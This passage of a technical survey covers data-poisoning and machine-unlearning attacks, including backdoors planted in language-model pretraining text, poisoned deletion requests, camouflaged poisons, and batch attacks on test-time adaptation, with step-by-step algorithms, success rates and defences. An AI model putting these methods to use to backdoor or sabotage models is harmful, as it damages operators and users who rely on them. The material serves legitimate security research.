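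The objection about random seeds largely doesn't apply to the later attacks, because the success rates above come from victims with new starting weights. Chance still matters when there are few poisons. Huang and colleagues trained 300 victims on the same 500 poisons for one target bird, and about half of the victims misclassified the bird. The effects of poisoned images can carry over between seeds better than those of the ordinary text that Lee and colleagues tested, because the attacker selects for effects that carry over, either by averaging over many models or by using large enough perturbations.

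Poisons are less effective when the victim uses data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training. On CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew poisons succeeded every time without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim used it and the attacker had not accounted for it. Success rose to 91% when Geiping and colleagues applied random crops and flips to the poisons while crafting them and differentiated through those operations. MetaPoison's poisons lost only a little effectiveness under augmentation, even though the attacker had not prepared for it, and they also remained effective under changes in batch size and learning rate.

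Architecture remains the largest obstacle. The table gives results for Witches' Brew on a public benchmark with 100 fixed attack scenarios, in which the attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. None of the four earlier attacks in the comparison exceeded 4% on any of these networks.

| Surrogates used for crafting | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
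|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four models | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The poisons carry over to MobileNet-V2 but mostly fail on VGG11. Adding VGG11 to the surrogates fixes this, but requires the attacker to guess the victim's architecture in advance. MetaPoison's poisons transferred better in a different setting. Those crafted on a ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other networks, one of them a VGG13. The choice of surrogate matters, since poisons crafted on the VGG13 worked much less well on the ResNet-20.

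Both groups also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users could not see its architecture or training procedure. MetaPoison succeeded in over 15% of trials on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Geiping and colleagues tried one ImageNet target with 0.1% of the data poisoned and a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them. These attacks can therefore work on an unknown system, but not reliably.

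The victim may also collect only some of the poisons, but this is a small problem for the attacker. Huang and colleagues found that 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 did more harm than 500 crafted as a complete set. Witches' Brew succeeded in three of five ImageNet trials even after the victim discarded 70% of the training data, including some of the poisons.

Engstrom and colleagues need a smoothed training procedure to get useful gradients, so poisons meant to cause general damage must also work on a model trained in the ordinary way. Their poisons lowered such a model's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 14 under the smoothed procedure.

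### Language models and learned environments

Text is harder to optimise than images because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts gradient matching to the pre-training of language models by optimising a vector of continuous parameters for each position in the poisoned text. The attacker wants the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret reply. They craft text whose gradient resembles that of the secret pair, rather than including the pair itself, because the model's owner could block the model from repeating training text word for word.

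Attackers of large models may not need bilevel methods. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which cites 2025 work by Souly and colleagues, successful poisoning takes surprisingly few documents, whatever the size of the model or dataset. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* formulates harmful fine-tuning as a bilevel problem. In this attack, an attacker submits a small dataset to undo a model's safety training. But the survey's formulation has the attacker build the dataset using predefined rules, so the bilevel problem describes the attacker's aim, not how the attacker finds the examples.

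Poisoning can also corrupt an agent's learned model of its environment. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the inner process optimises the agent's policy in the corrupted model, and the attacker minimises the reward this policy earns in the real environment. A second term in the outer objective keeps the corrupted model close to the real environment. The attack uses BOME, the penalty method from the tests on unlearnable examples, to avoid computing the exact hypergradient.

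### Defences

The simplest defence is to remove training images that look unusual to the network. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the data poisoned. The filter discarded 500 images, of which 248 were poisons, whereas discarding 500 at random would have caught 200. In the network's internal representation, the poisons are mixed in with the clean images. Huang and colleagues likewise saw no collision between their poisons and the target in that representation, which suggests that defences designed to detect such collisions would miss these poisons.

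Differentially private training limits the influence of individual examples by clipping gradients and adding noise. This weakens the poisons, but in tests by Geiping and colleagues, reducing the attack success rate below 15% also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 points. An attacker who knows the noise level can restore some of the poisons' effectiveness by adding similar noise while crafting them.

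A more recent test, from *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), did detect Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, and checks whether the sets produced from two versions of the training data still overlap. The experiment compared the original data with the same data after poisoning, so a victim who has only the poisoned version would need some other trusted data. *SAGE* (2026) also needs trusted data, because it cleans poisoned data by similarity to verified examples.

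## How can a request to unlearn data be turned into an attack?

An attacker can harm a model by requesting that data be unlearned, as well as by poisoning the data it learns from. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data erased, and Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, note that regulators have extended this right to models trained on the data. The sure way to comply is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but doing so for every request is too expensive for most operators. Machine unlearning replaces retraining with a short update to the existing weights. Because the update depends on the data in the request, whoever writes the request has some control over the new weights.

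### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Training lowers the loss on each example by stepping against its gradient. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods for neural networks, steps the other way. For a forget set of $m$ examples, the operator computes

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the step size of the unlearning.

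This raises the loss on the forget set, but the step can also damage predictions that the model should keep, because the same weights serve the retain set. Two variants try to prevent this. Let $L_f$ and $L_r$ be the average losses on the forget set and the retain set. The first variant minimises $-L_f + L_r$, which lowers the loss on the retained data while raising it on the forgotten data. The second minimises $-L_f$ plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's.

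Honest requests do little harm. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues tuned the unlearning so that the model's accuracy on the forgotten images fell to about its accuracy on images it had never seen. Accuracy stayed at about 98 to 99% on the retain set and 87 to 88% on the test set.

The two variants offer less protection than they seem to, because the unlearning takes only one step from the original weights. Huang and colleagues used forget sets of 10 to 100 images, which fit in a single batch of 128. At the original weights the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the penalty cannot influence the step. The gradient of $L_r$ is also small there, because training has just minimised almost the same loss. Both penalties would begin to have a real effect at a second step.

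### Differentiating through the request

The attacker wants to choose $x$ so that the retain loss after unlearning, $L_r(\theta'(x))$, is as high as possible. For a single example, $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta; x)$. The original weights $\theta$ do not depend on $x$, because the training is already over. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}L_r(\theta'(x)) = \eta\, \nabla^2_{x\theta}\,\ell(\theta; x)\;\nabla_\theta L_r(\theta').$$

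This is the general unrolling formula with $K = 1$. It contains no product of Hessians because no later update steps follow. The attacker computes the right-hand side as a mixed product with the vector $v = \nabla_\theta L_r(\theta')$, evaluating $v$ at the weights after unlearning and the mixed derivative at the weights before unlearning.

For example, let a model predict $\theta x$, with $\theta = 0.9$, and let the loss on an example with label 1 be $\frac12(\theta x - 1)^2$. The retained examples all have $x = 1$ and label 1, so $L_r = \frac12(\theta-1)^2$. If a user asks to unlearn one such example, its gradient is $-0.1$, so an unlearning step with $\eta = 1$ lowers $\theta$ to 0.8 and the retain loss becomes 0.02. Here $v = -0.2$ and the mixed derivative is $2\theta x - 1 = 0.8$, so the attacker's gradient is $-0.16$ and the attacker should lower $x$. At $x = 0.5$ the example's gradient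 is $-0.275$, so unlearning it lowers $\theta$ to 0.625 and raises the retain loss to 0.070, 3.5 times the loss after unlearning the example with $x = 1$.

The attack works here because the model fits its training examples well. An unaltered example therefore has a small gradient, and unlearning it moves the weights only slightly. The model fits the altered example badly, so gradient ascent on its loss moves the weights much further. In a network with many weights, the attacker also controls the direction of the step. Huang and colleagues suspect that networks are vulnerable because small changes to the pixels can cause much larger changes to these gradients.

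Their white-box algorithm puts the formula in a loop:

1. Start from training images that the attacker contributed, and keep their labels.
2. Simulate the unlearning of the current images, always from the original weights, to get $\theta'$.
3. Compute the retain loss at $\theta'$ and backpropagate through the unlearning step to the pixels.
4. Move the pixels in the direction that raises the retain loss. An attacker who wants to avoid detection then projects each image back into an $\ell_2$ ball around the original.
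5. Repeat, for up to 5,000 rounds, and submit the result as a deletion request.

In the black-box version, the attacker estimates the slope by the two-point method. The algorithm maintains a small pool of candidate perturbations and, after each round, keeps those that do the most damage. This attacker needs more access than "black-box" suggests, because every evaluation requires someone to run the unlearning procedure on a trial forget set and reveal the resulting retain loss. A run of 1,000 rounds needs at least 2,000 such trials, and no sensible operator would process that many deletion requests and report the damage from each. The attacker could instead run the trials on a surrogate model, which would make this a transfer attack.

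### How much damage the requests do

After white-box attacks, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing among its ten classes, and the ImageNet figure, for a thousand classes, is close to zero. The table gives the largest drop in retain accuracy, in percentage points, that Huang and colleagues found among several random forget sets. The white-box columns use the variant that runs gradient descent on the retain set.

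| Images in the forget set | White-box, CIFAR-10 | White-box, ImageNet | Black-box, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, ImageNet | Transfer from a surrogate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 42.1 | 80.3 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 35.0 | 92.8 | 37.4 |
| 50 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 20.3 | 94.6 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 89.3 | 96.7 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 3.9 |

These figures are worst cases after a search over the attack's settings. The averages for the black-box attack on ImageNet are much lower. With 50 images, the mean drop was 55.8 points with a standard deviation of 45.6, so some forget sets destroyed the model and others hardly affected it.

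The black-box results for CIFAR-10 are in doubt. The text of the October 2024 preprint reports a drop in test accuracy of up to 89.6 points, but the largest drop in its results table is 42.1. The preprint's abstract gives an accuracy of 8.5% after the attack, which agrees with the text, and the abstract of the 2025 published version repeats that figure. In a separate experiment in the preprint, a black-box attack that started from random pixels reduced accuracy by 67 points with 10 images, so the method can exceed the drops in the table. The larger figure may come from a better-tuned run, but the two abstracts don't resolve the discrepancy.

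Black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 get weaker as the forget set grows. One would expect this because two-point estimates get noisier as the number of pixels rises.

To test transfer, Huang and colleagues crafted forget sets on a ResNet-18 they had trained, then submitted them to a model from a public unlearning competition without knowing that model's training details. Sets of 10 images lowered its retain accuracy by 48 points on average, while sets of 100 lowered it by less than 4. The attack transferred much more easily between unlearning methods. With 20 images, the largest drop was between 91 and 95 points, whichever of the three methods the attacker prepared for and whichever other one the model used. The three methods take nearly the same first step, so the results are little evidence of how well the attack would transfer to a different kind of unlearning procedure.

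An attacker can also target a single class. Huang and colleagues replaced the retain loss with the loss on one CIFAR-10 class and kept the drop in accuracy on other classes below 10 points. Accuracy on the chosen class fell by 17 to 94 points, and automobiles were the hardest class to damage.

Earlier attacks on unlearning fix their target in advance, so each new target requires a new optimisation. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of three weaknesses of such attacks. The other two are that they handle many requests inefficiently and that non-convex losses make them unstable.

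### Can the operator check the request?

The attack depends on the operator unlearning whatever images a user sends, including altered images that were never in the training set. The obvious defence is to compare each image with the training data, but the operator can't require an exact match because an honest user may have re-saved the photograph in a compressed format. Huang and colleagues simulated such users by re-encoding images as JPEG files at three quality levels. They tested six measures of distance: four kinds of image hash (a short fingerprint of the picture), LPIPS (which compares a neural network's internal features), and the $\ell_2$ distance between pixels. The hashes and LPIPS suit an operator who can't keep the original images.

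The table shows how well each measure separated adversarial requests from honest ones, as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image lies further from the training data than a random honest one. A perfect check would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges run from the lowest JPEG quality to the highest.

| Check | AUC, unrestricted attack | AUC, attack within an $\ell_2$ ball |
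|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | 0.84–0.96 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Perceptual hashing | 0.94–0.99 | 0.13–0.43 |
| Difference hashing | 0.92–0.99 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Wavelet hashing | 0.80–0.93 | 0.18–0.37 |
| LPIPS | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 0.87–1.00 | 0.00 |

All six checks catch an attacker who changes the images freely but miss one who stays within the ball. Staying within the ball reduced the damage from a 100-image request only from 92.8 to 84.1 points. An AUC of zero means that every adversarial image was closer to its original than every honest JPEG copy. The operator can't reverse the rule and reject the closest images, because that would also reject honest users' exact copies, which have a distance of zero.

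An operator who stores the training images has a better option, which is to look up the stored image nearest to each submitted one and unlearn that instead. This discards the perturbation altogether. The attacker can then only choose which real images to delete. To first order, one step of gradient ascent changes the retain loss by

$$\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L_r(\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

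so an attacker who knows the weights could score every available image by its dot product and request the highest-scoring ones. This is gradient matching, used to select data rather than to alter it. The score may be unreliable, however, because training leaves $\nabla_\theta L_r$ close to zero and the neglected curvature then matters.

Huang and colleagues tried the simplest form of selection, drawing 3,000 random forget sets of each size and looking for the worst. With 10 images, the worst set left an error of 30.9% on the retain set, compared with 3.8% for the average one. With 100 images, the worst set left an error of only 1.1%. Selection alone is therefore a real but much smaller threat, and it weakens as the forget set grows. If the model is retrained from scratch without the chosen images, however, larger sets give the attacker slightly more influence, because the model loses more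 data.

### A linear model in which a few examples flip all the rest

Huang and colleagues also proved that such attacks exist even when the unlearning method is perfect for honest requests. They consider $n$ training examples with $d$ features each. The features are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$, so each example is a vector of length about 1, and any two are almost perpendicular if $d$ is large. The labels $y_i$ are $1$ or $-1$. Learning adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label:

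$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The model classifies $x$ by the sign of $h^\top x$. To unlearn an example, the operator subtracts $y_i x_i$ from $h$, which gives exactly the model that retraining would have produced.

The margin $y_i\, h^\top x_i$ is positive if the model classifies example $i$ correctly. It equals $\|x_i\|^2$, which is about 1, plus tiny overlaps with the other examples. So the trained model classifies every training example correctly, with a margin of about 1. Since $h$ is a sum of $n$ nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, its length is about $\sqrt n$.

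Now the attacker asks the operator to unlearn $m$ examples, after shifting each of them by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $y_i h/\|h\|$. When the operator subtracts a shifted example, the label cancels ($y_i^2 = 1$) and $\varepsilon h/\|h\|$ goes with it. All the shifts point the same way once multiplied by their labels, so they add up. The operator removes an extra $\frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt n}h$, and the margin of each retained example falls to about

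$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, forgetting one example removes 0.05 of every retained example's margin. Twenty requests bring the margins to about zero, and a few more make the model misclassify the entire retain set. This works only if the overlaps are negligible, which requires $d$ to be far larger than $n^2 = 10{,}000$. The attacker needs to know $h$ but does not need to see any retained example.

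According to the published proof, unlearning turns $h$ into a negative multiple of itself. This is not quite right, because the new sum omits the forgotten examples, but the same conclusion follows from the margins.

The theorem has limits as an explanation of the experiments, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of them. The model is linear, and it has too few examples for its many features to predict well on new data. The shift is also half as long as the example itself. Most importantly, the shifts accumulate because the operator sums the contributions of the forgotten examples, whereas the networks' unlearning procedure averages them, so a larger forget set does not by itself make the attack on the networks stronger.

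### Planting the data before deleting it

An attacker can get past any check on an unlearning request by first getting the data into the training set. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, attack graph neural networks this way. These networks predict a label for each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a social network the nodes are accounts, and users can only ask to delete accounts that exist. The attacker therefore creates fake accounts, waits until the operator has trained on them, and then asks to delete them.

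This attacker has three aims. The model should perform normally after training, it should fail once the fake nodes are unlearned, and it should survive other people's deletion requests, so that the damage does not appear early. Let $L_U(\theta)$ be the loss on the unlabelled nodes whose labels the model has to predict. The attacker maximises

$$L_U(\theta_{\text{fake}}) - \lambda\, L_U(\theta_{\text{honest}}),$$

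where $\theta_{\text{fake}}$ are the weights after unlearning the fake nodes and $\theta_{\text{honest}}$ those after unlearning some ordinary ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the importance of staying hidden.

The attacker doesn't know the operator's model, its unlearning method or the true labels. Instead, the attacker guesses the labels with a surrogate network and approximates the operator's unlearning with a single gradient step on the retain loss minus a multiple of the forget loss. The attacker then backpropagates through this step to the features and connections of the fake nodes. Connections are binary, so the algorithm gives each possible one a strength between 0 and 1 during the search and keeps the strongest few for each node at the end. Rounding after every step, as PGD would, could erase small changes before they accumulate.

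The fake nodes affect both training and unlearning, so the full problem has two processes in sequence. But the algorithm takes the trained weights as a fixed input and differentiates only through the unlearning. It also computes the loss with the fake nodes still attached to the graph, where they can influence their neighbours directly. This direct influence would disappear if the operator removed the fake nodes before making predictions.

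Zhang and colleagues added fake nodes equal to 5% of each graph, with five connections each. The table gives accuracy before and after the deletion request. GIF and CEU are unlearning methods based on influence functions, which use implicit differentiation to estimate the effect of removing data.

| Fake nodes and unlearning method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, GIF | 81.6% → 61.0% | 73.8% → 20.7% | 83.5% → 24.4% | 43.2% → 28.6% |
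| Optimised, CEU | 79.0% → 58.0% | 72.7% → 22.8% | 81.0% → 21.5% | 43.2% → 28.6% |
| Optimised, gradient ascent | 82.6% → 47.9% | 73.5% → 41.4% | 82.8% → 68.0% | 43.2% → 30.1% |
| Random, gradient ascent | 83.0% → 51.7% | 71.7% → 46.1% | 82.8% → 70.4% | 44.3% → 43.2% |

The attack transfers well from the simulated step to GIF and CEU. Against GIF, random nodes caused almost no damage on three of the four graphs and about 5 points on Pubmed, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the effect. Against gradient ascent, however, randomly generated nodes did nearly as much harm as optimised ones on the first three graphs, even though this is the method the attacker simulates. Much of that damage occurs because gradient ascent works badly on unusual data, whoever supplies it.

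The term for honest deletions helped conceal the attack on Citeseer. Without it, unlearning an ordinary node lowered the score from 73.8% to 65.2%, which might have alerted the operator. With it, the score stayed at 72.9% and the attack was about as strong. The attack was less well hidden on Cora, where the fake nodes lowered accuracy by about 3 points before any deletion, compared with a model trained without them.

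### Making unlearning slow

Marchant and colleagues had a different target, the computing time that unlearning is supposed to save. They attacked certified removal, a method that guarantees that the unlearned model is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. It applies to linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. During training, the operator adds random noise to the objective, with standard deviation $\sigma$. To remove data $D'$, the operator shifts the weights by

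$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta R(\theta; D'),$$

where $R$ is the training loss and $H$ is its Hessian on all the data. This is implicit differentiation again, which estimates where the minimum moves when the data disappear.

The shift is not exact, so the operator keeps a running bound $\beta$ on the gradient that remains at the new weights. Each removal adds

$$\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|$$

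to the bound, where $X$ is the matrix of remaining data and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. Once $\beta$ is too large for the noise to hide the error, the operator has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a fast update. Nothing in the guarantee limits how often this happens. The attacker therefore plants slightly altered training examples with correct labels that add as much as possible to $\beta$ when the operator removes them.

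This is a bilevel problem because the size of the shift depends on the trained weights, which depend on the planted examples. The outer objective is the addition to $\beta$ rather than a loss on any prediction, so the model's accuracy barely changes and measuring it would not reveal the attack.

The main test used logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s. The operator could process about 132 ordinary deletion requests before having to retrain, but only about 8 with planted examples. If retraining takes as long as 1,000 fast updates, the planted examples raise the average computation per request from the equivalent of about 8.5 updates to about 110. This is thirteen times as much, though still far less than retraining for every request. On three other datasets, the number of requests between retrainings fell by 67 to 79%.

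The operator can resist by adding more noise or regularising the model more strongly, which makes it less sensitive to single examples. With the strongest settings that Marchant and colleagues tried, retraining became necessary only after 512 planted requests, compared with 1,640 honest ones. Such settings tend to reduce accuracy.

The bilevel part of the attack mattered little. Marchant and colleagues simplified the attacker's problem by treating the weights as independent of the planted examples and replacing the full expression for $\beta$ with the length of $\Delta\theta$. The number of requests between retrainings rose only from 7.0 to 8.2, and crafting the examples took less than a quarter of the time. They attribute the small increase to the small share of planted data, which hardly moves the trained weights. An attacker who knew the model's architecture but had only similar data did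 about as well as one who could see the operator's data and weights.

The attack requires an unlearning method whose running time depends on the data. Linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models have exact updates that always take the same time, so the attack cannot slow them down. It cannot slow down gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps either, but that method does not guarantee that the data are gone.

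### Backdoors that a deletion switches on

All the attacks on accuracy so far, except the selection of real images, exploit errors in approximate unlearning. Camouflaged poisoning does not need these errors. The attacker plants two groups of examples: poisons that teach the model a wrong response, and camouflage that teaches it the right one. Their effects cancel out while both groups are present. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the camouflage, leaving only the poisons.

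Suppose, for example, that a model is just the average of its data. If 100 honest points average 0 and the attacker adds one point at 10 and another at $-10$, the average is still 0. If the operator then deletes the point at $-10$, the average of the remaining 101 points is about 0.1. The operator has unlearned the point perfectly, and retraining from scratch would give the same result.

Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) developed this attack in *Hidden Poison* to make an image classifier misclassify one chosen image. They used gradient matching to create both the poisons and the camouflage. The poisons' gradient is made to match that of the chosen image with the wrong label, and the camouflage's gradient is made to match that of the same image with the correct label. This avoids differentiating through two training runs, one with the camouflage and one without, which the exact problem would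 require.

The same idea can hide a backdoor. An attacker might plant some images with a trigger and a wrong label, and others with the trigger and the correct label, then later withdraw the second group. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes two ways to create a backdoor. In one, the attacker first poisons a few training examples with a trigger. In the other, the attacker poisons nothing and only chooses which of their own genuine contributions to withdraw. Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing wrong in this second case, but the attacker has less control because the examples are fixed.

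An attacker might also want the reverse, a backdoor that works until a deletion request removes it along with the evidence. Ordinary poisons are poorly suited to this, because unlearning may not remove their effect. Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining when the aim is to remove poisoned data. The attacker would therefore have to simulate the operator's unlearning step while crafting the poisons, so that unlearning does remove their effect. The same finding means that a defender who identifies the poisoned examples and unlearns them may leave the backdoor in place.

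### Unlearning a trigger that nobody has seen

A defender can also try to remove the backdoor's effect without finding the examples that caused it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed such a method, I-BAU, in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*. "Unlearning" here means removing a behaviour rather than the influence of chosen training data. The defender needs the model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images.

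A trigger changes the model's answer on almost any image that carries it. So the defender searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that, added to all the clean images at once, causes the most errors, and trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

Unlike in adversarial training, all the images share the same $\delta$. The model learns to ignore the suspected trigger by keeping the correct labels when the trigger is present.

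This is a min-max problem. By Danskin's theorem, the indirect term of the hypergradient would vanish if the defender found the exact worst perturbation, which seems to make an implicit hypergradient pointless. But the search for $\delta$ stops early. Some slope $\nabla_\delta H$ remains, and the implicit formula turns it into the term

$$-\,\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}H\,\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla_\delta H.$$

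The last two factors, with the minus sign, form a Newton step, which estimates how far $\delta$ still has to move to reach the maximum. Multiplying this step by the mixed derivative converts it into a correction to the defender's gradient. The term therefore estimates the gradient that the defender would have computed after finishing the search.

For example, let $H = \delta\theta - \frac12\delta^2$, with $\delta$ unbounded. The worst perturbation is $\delta = \theta$ and the worst-case loss is $\frac12\theta^2$, so the correct gradient at $\theta = 1$ is 1. A defender who stops at $\delta = 0.5$ and ignores the indirect term gets a gradient of 0.5. The remaining slope in $\delta$ is 0.5, the curvature is $-1$ and the mixed derivative is 1, so the correction is 0.5 and the total is exactly 1. In a network the correction is only approximate, and the Newton step is reliable only near a maximum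 where the loss curves downwards in every direction. I-BAU also approximates the product by iteration instead of inverting the matrix.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU against seven backdoor attacks on two datasets and compared it with six other defences. It usually matched or beat the best of them, and it still worked with only 100 clean images, where the others failed. The formulation assumes that a bounded perturbation, the same for every image, can imitate the trigger, which fits less well when the trigger differs from image to image. If camouflage is still suppressing the backdoor when the defender searches for a trigger, the search may find little to remove, so a cautious defender would repeat it after processing deletion requests.

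## How are models attacked that adapt or optimise while making predictions?

Some models run an optimisation while answering a query, unlike training and unlearning, which finish beforehand. Some of these models adjust themselves to each batch of inputs, so one user's images can change the predictions for another's. Others fit a small neural network to each input and classify the fitted weights, so an attacker who changes the input has to predict how those weights will change.

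### Models that adapt to each batch

Image classifiers lose accuracy when images differ from their training data, for instance because of fog or camera noise. Test-time adaptation recovers some of this accuracy by adjusting the model to unlabelled batches of the new images. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy gains of more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C, which are corrupted versions of standard image datasets.

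These gains depend on batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the values inside a network. In each channel of the layer, it turns a value $h$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. An ordinary model keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ it estimated during training, while an adapting model recomputes them from the current batch. Some methods do nothing else. Others, such as TENT, also take a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the predictions. For one image the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$. It is low when the model is confident, so the step makes the model more confident about the new images.

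Now suppose an attacker contributes a few images $X_{\text{mal}}$ to a batch $X$, and wants the model to give another user's image $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Writing $H$ for the average entropy over the batch, the attacker solves

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}} L\big(\theta^*(X), x_t, y_{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(X) = \big\{\mu(X),\ \sigma(X),\ \arg\min_{\gamma,\beta} H(X;\gamma,\beta)\big\}.$$

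The rest of the weights stay fixed. For example, suppose 190 of the 200 values in a channel average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's 10 images all produce the value 8. The mean of the batch rises to 0.4 and the standard deviation to about 2. If the target image's value is 0.3, it is normalised to $-0.05$. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the target image loses this feature even though the image itself has not been altered.

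### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack is built on this effect. Let $z_t$ and $z_j$ be the normalised values of the target and of one malicious image, and let $n$ be the number of values in the channel. Raising the malicious image's value $h_j$ changes $z_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_j} = -\frac{1 + z_t z_j}{n\sigma}.$$

One malicious image has little influence in a large batch, but the effects of several add up. Since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are given by explicit formulas, ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient of the target's prediction with respect to the malicious pixels. Only differentiating through the gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would require second derivatives.

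Wu and colleagues therefore leave that step out and treat $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as constant. This turns the attack into a single-level problem, which they solve with 500 rounds of PGD on the malicious images, recomputing the batch statistics each time. The victim's adaptation step is usually so small that simulating it made little difference to the attack's success. Leaving it out also means the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses. This shortcut does not work on a model without batch normalisation, where the gradient step is the only way to influence other people's predictions.

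The table gives attack success rates for batches of 200 images, with one randomly chosen target image and target label per batch. The last column shows the lowest rate among the six adaptation methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Malicious images | Statistics only | TENT | Lowest of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
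| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shortcut works less well when the victim adapts more strongly. With 5 malicious images on ImageNet-C, success against TENT fell from 76% to 52% when the adaptation step was five times as large, and to 58% when the victim took five steps instead of one. An attacker who unrolled these larger updates might regain some of the lost success. With 20 malicious images, the shortcut still succeeded almost every time. Larger steps are also a poor defence because they lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about 4 points.

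The attacker can also try to raise the error across all the other images in a batch. Twenty malicious images raised this error from 48% to 79% in an ImageNet-C batch. Even under a budget of 8/255, which keeps the changes nearly invisible, 32 malicious images achieved a success rate of almost 100% on ImageNet-C.

### Changing only the inputs that carry a trigger

The Distribution Invading Attack requires the attacker to read the other images in the batch, which is realistic for an insider but not for an ordinary user. It can also disturb predictions for images that resemble the target. An operator without labels can't measure accuracy, but could notice that the model suddenly predicts one class too often.

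Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, address both problems. Their attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to any image with a trigger, such as a sticker on a photographed object, and to treat all other images normally. The attacker knows the model's initial weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. Unlike with an ordinary backdoor, the attacker doesn't need access to the training data. The attack works when the attacker's images are in the same batch as the images with the trigger.

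The attacker has to prepare for images they will never see, so they rehearse on their own:

1. Divide the attacker's images at random into stand-ins for the victims, support images and stand-ins for ordinary users. Vary the proportions each time.
2. Add the trigger to the victims' stand-ins and the current perturbations to the support images.
3. Run all the images through the initial model as one batch.
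4. Compute an attack loss, which is low when the images with the trigger get the chosen label, and a stealth loss, which is the KL divergence between the ordinary images' predictions with and without the attack.
5. Average the gradients over several such batches, update the perturbations and project them back into a budget of 16/255.

Nguyen and Nguyen call this meta-learning, but their gradients pass only through the initial model's batch statistics. Like Wu and colleagues, they don't unroll any adaptation step.

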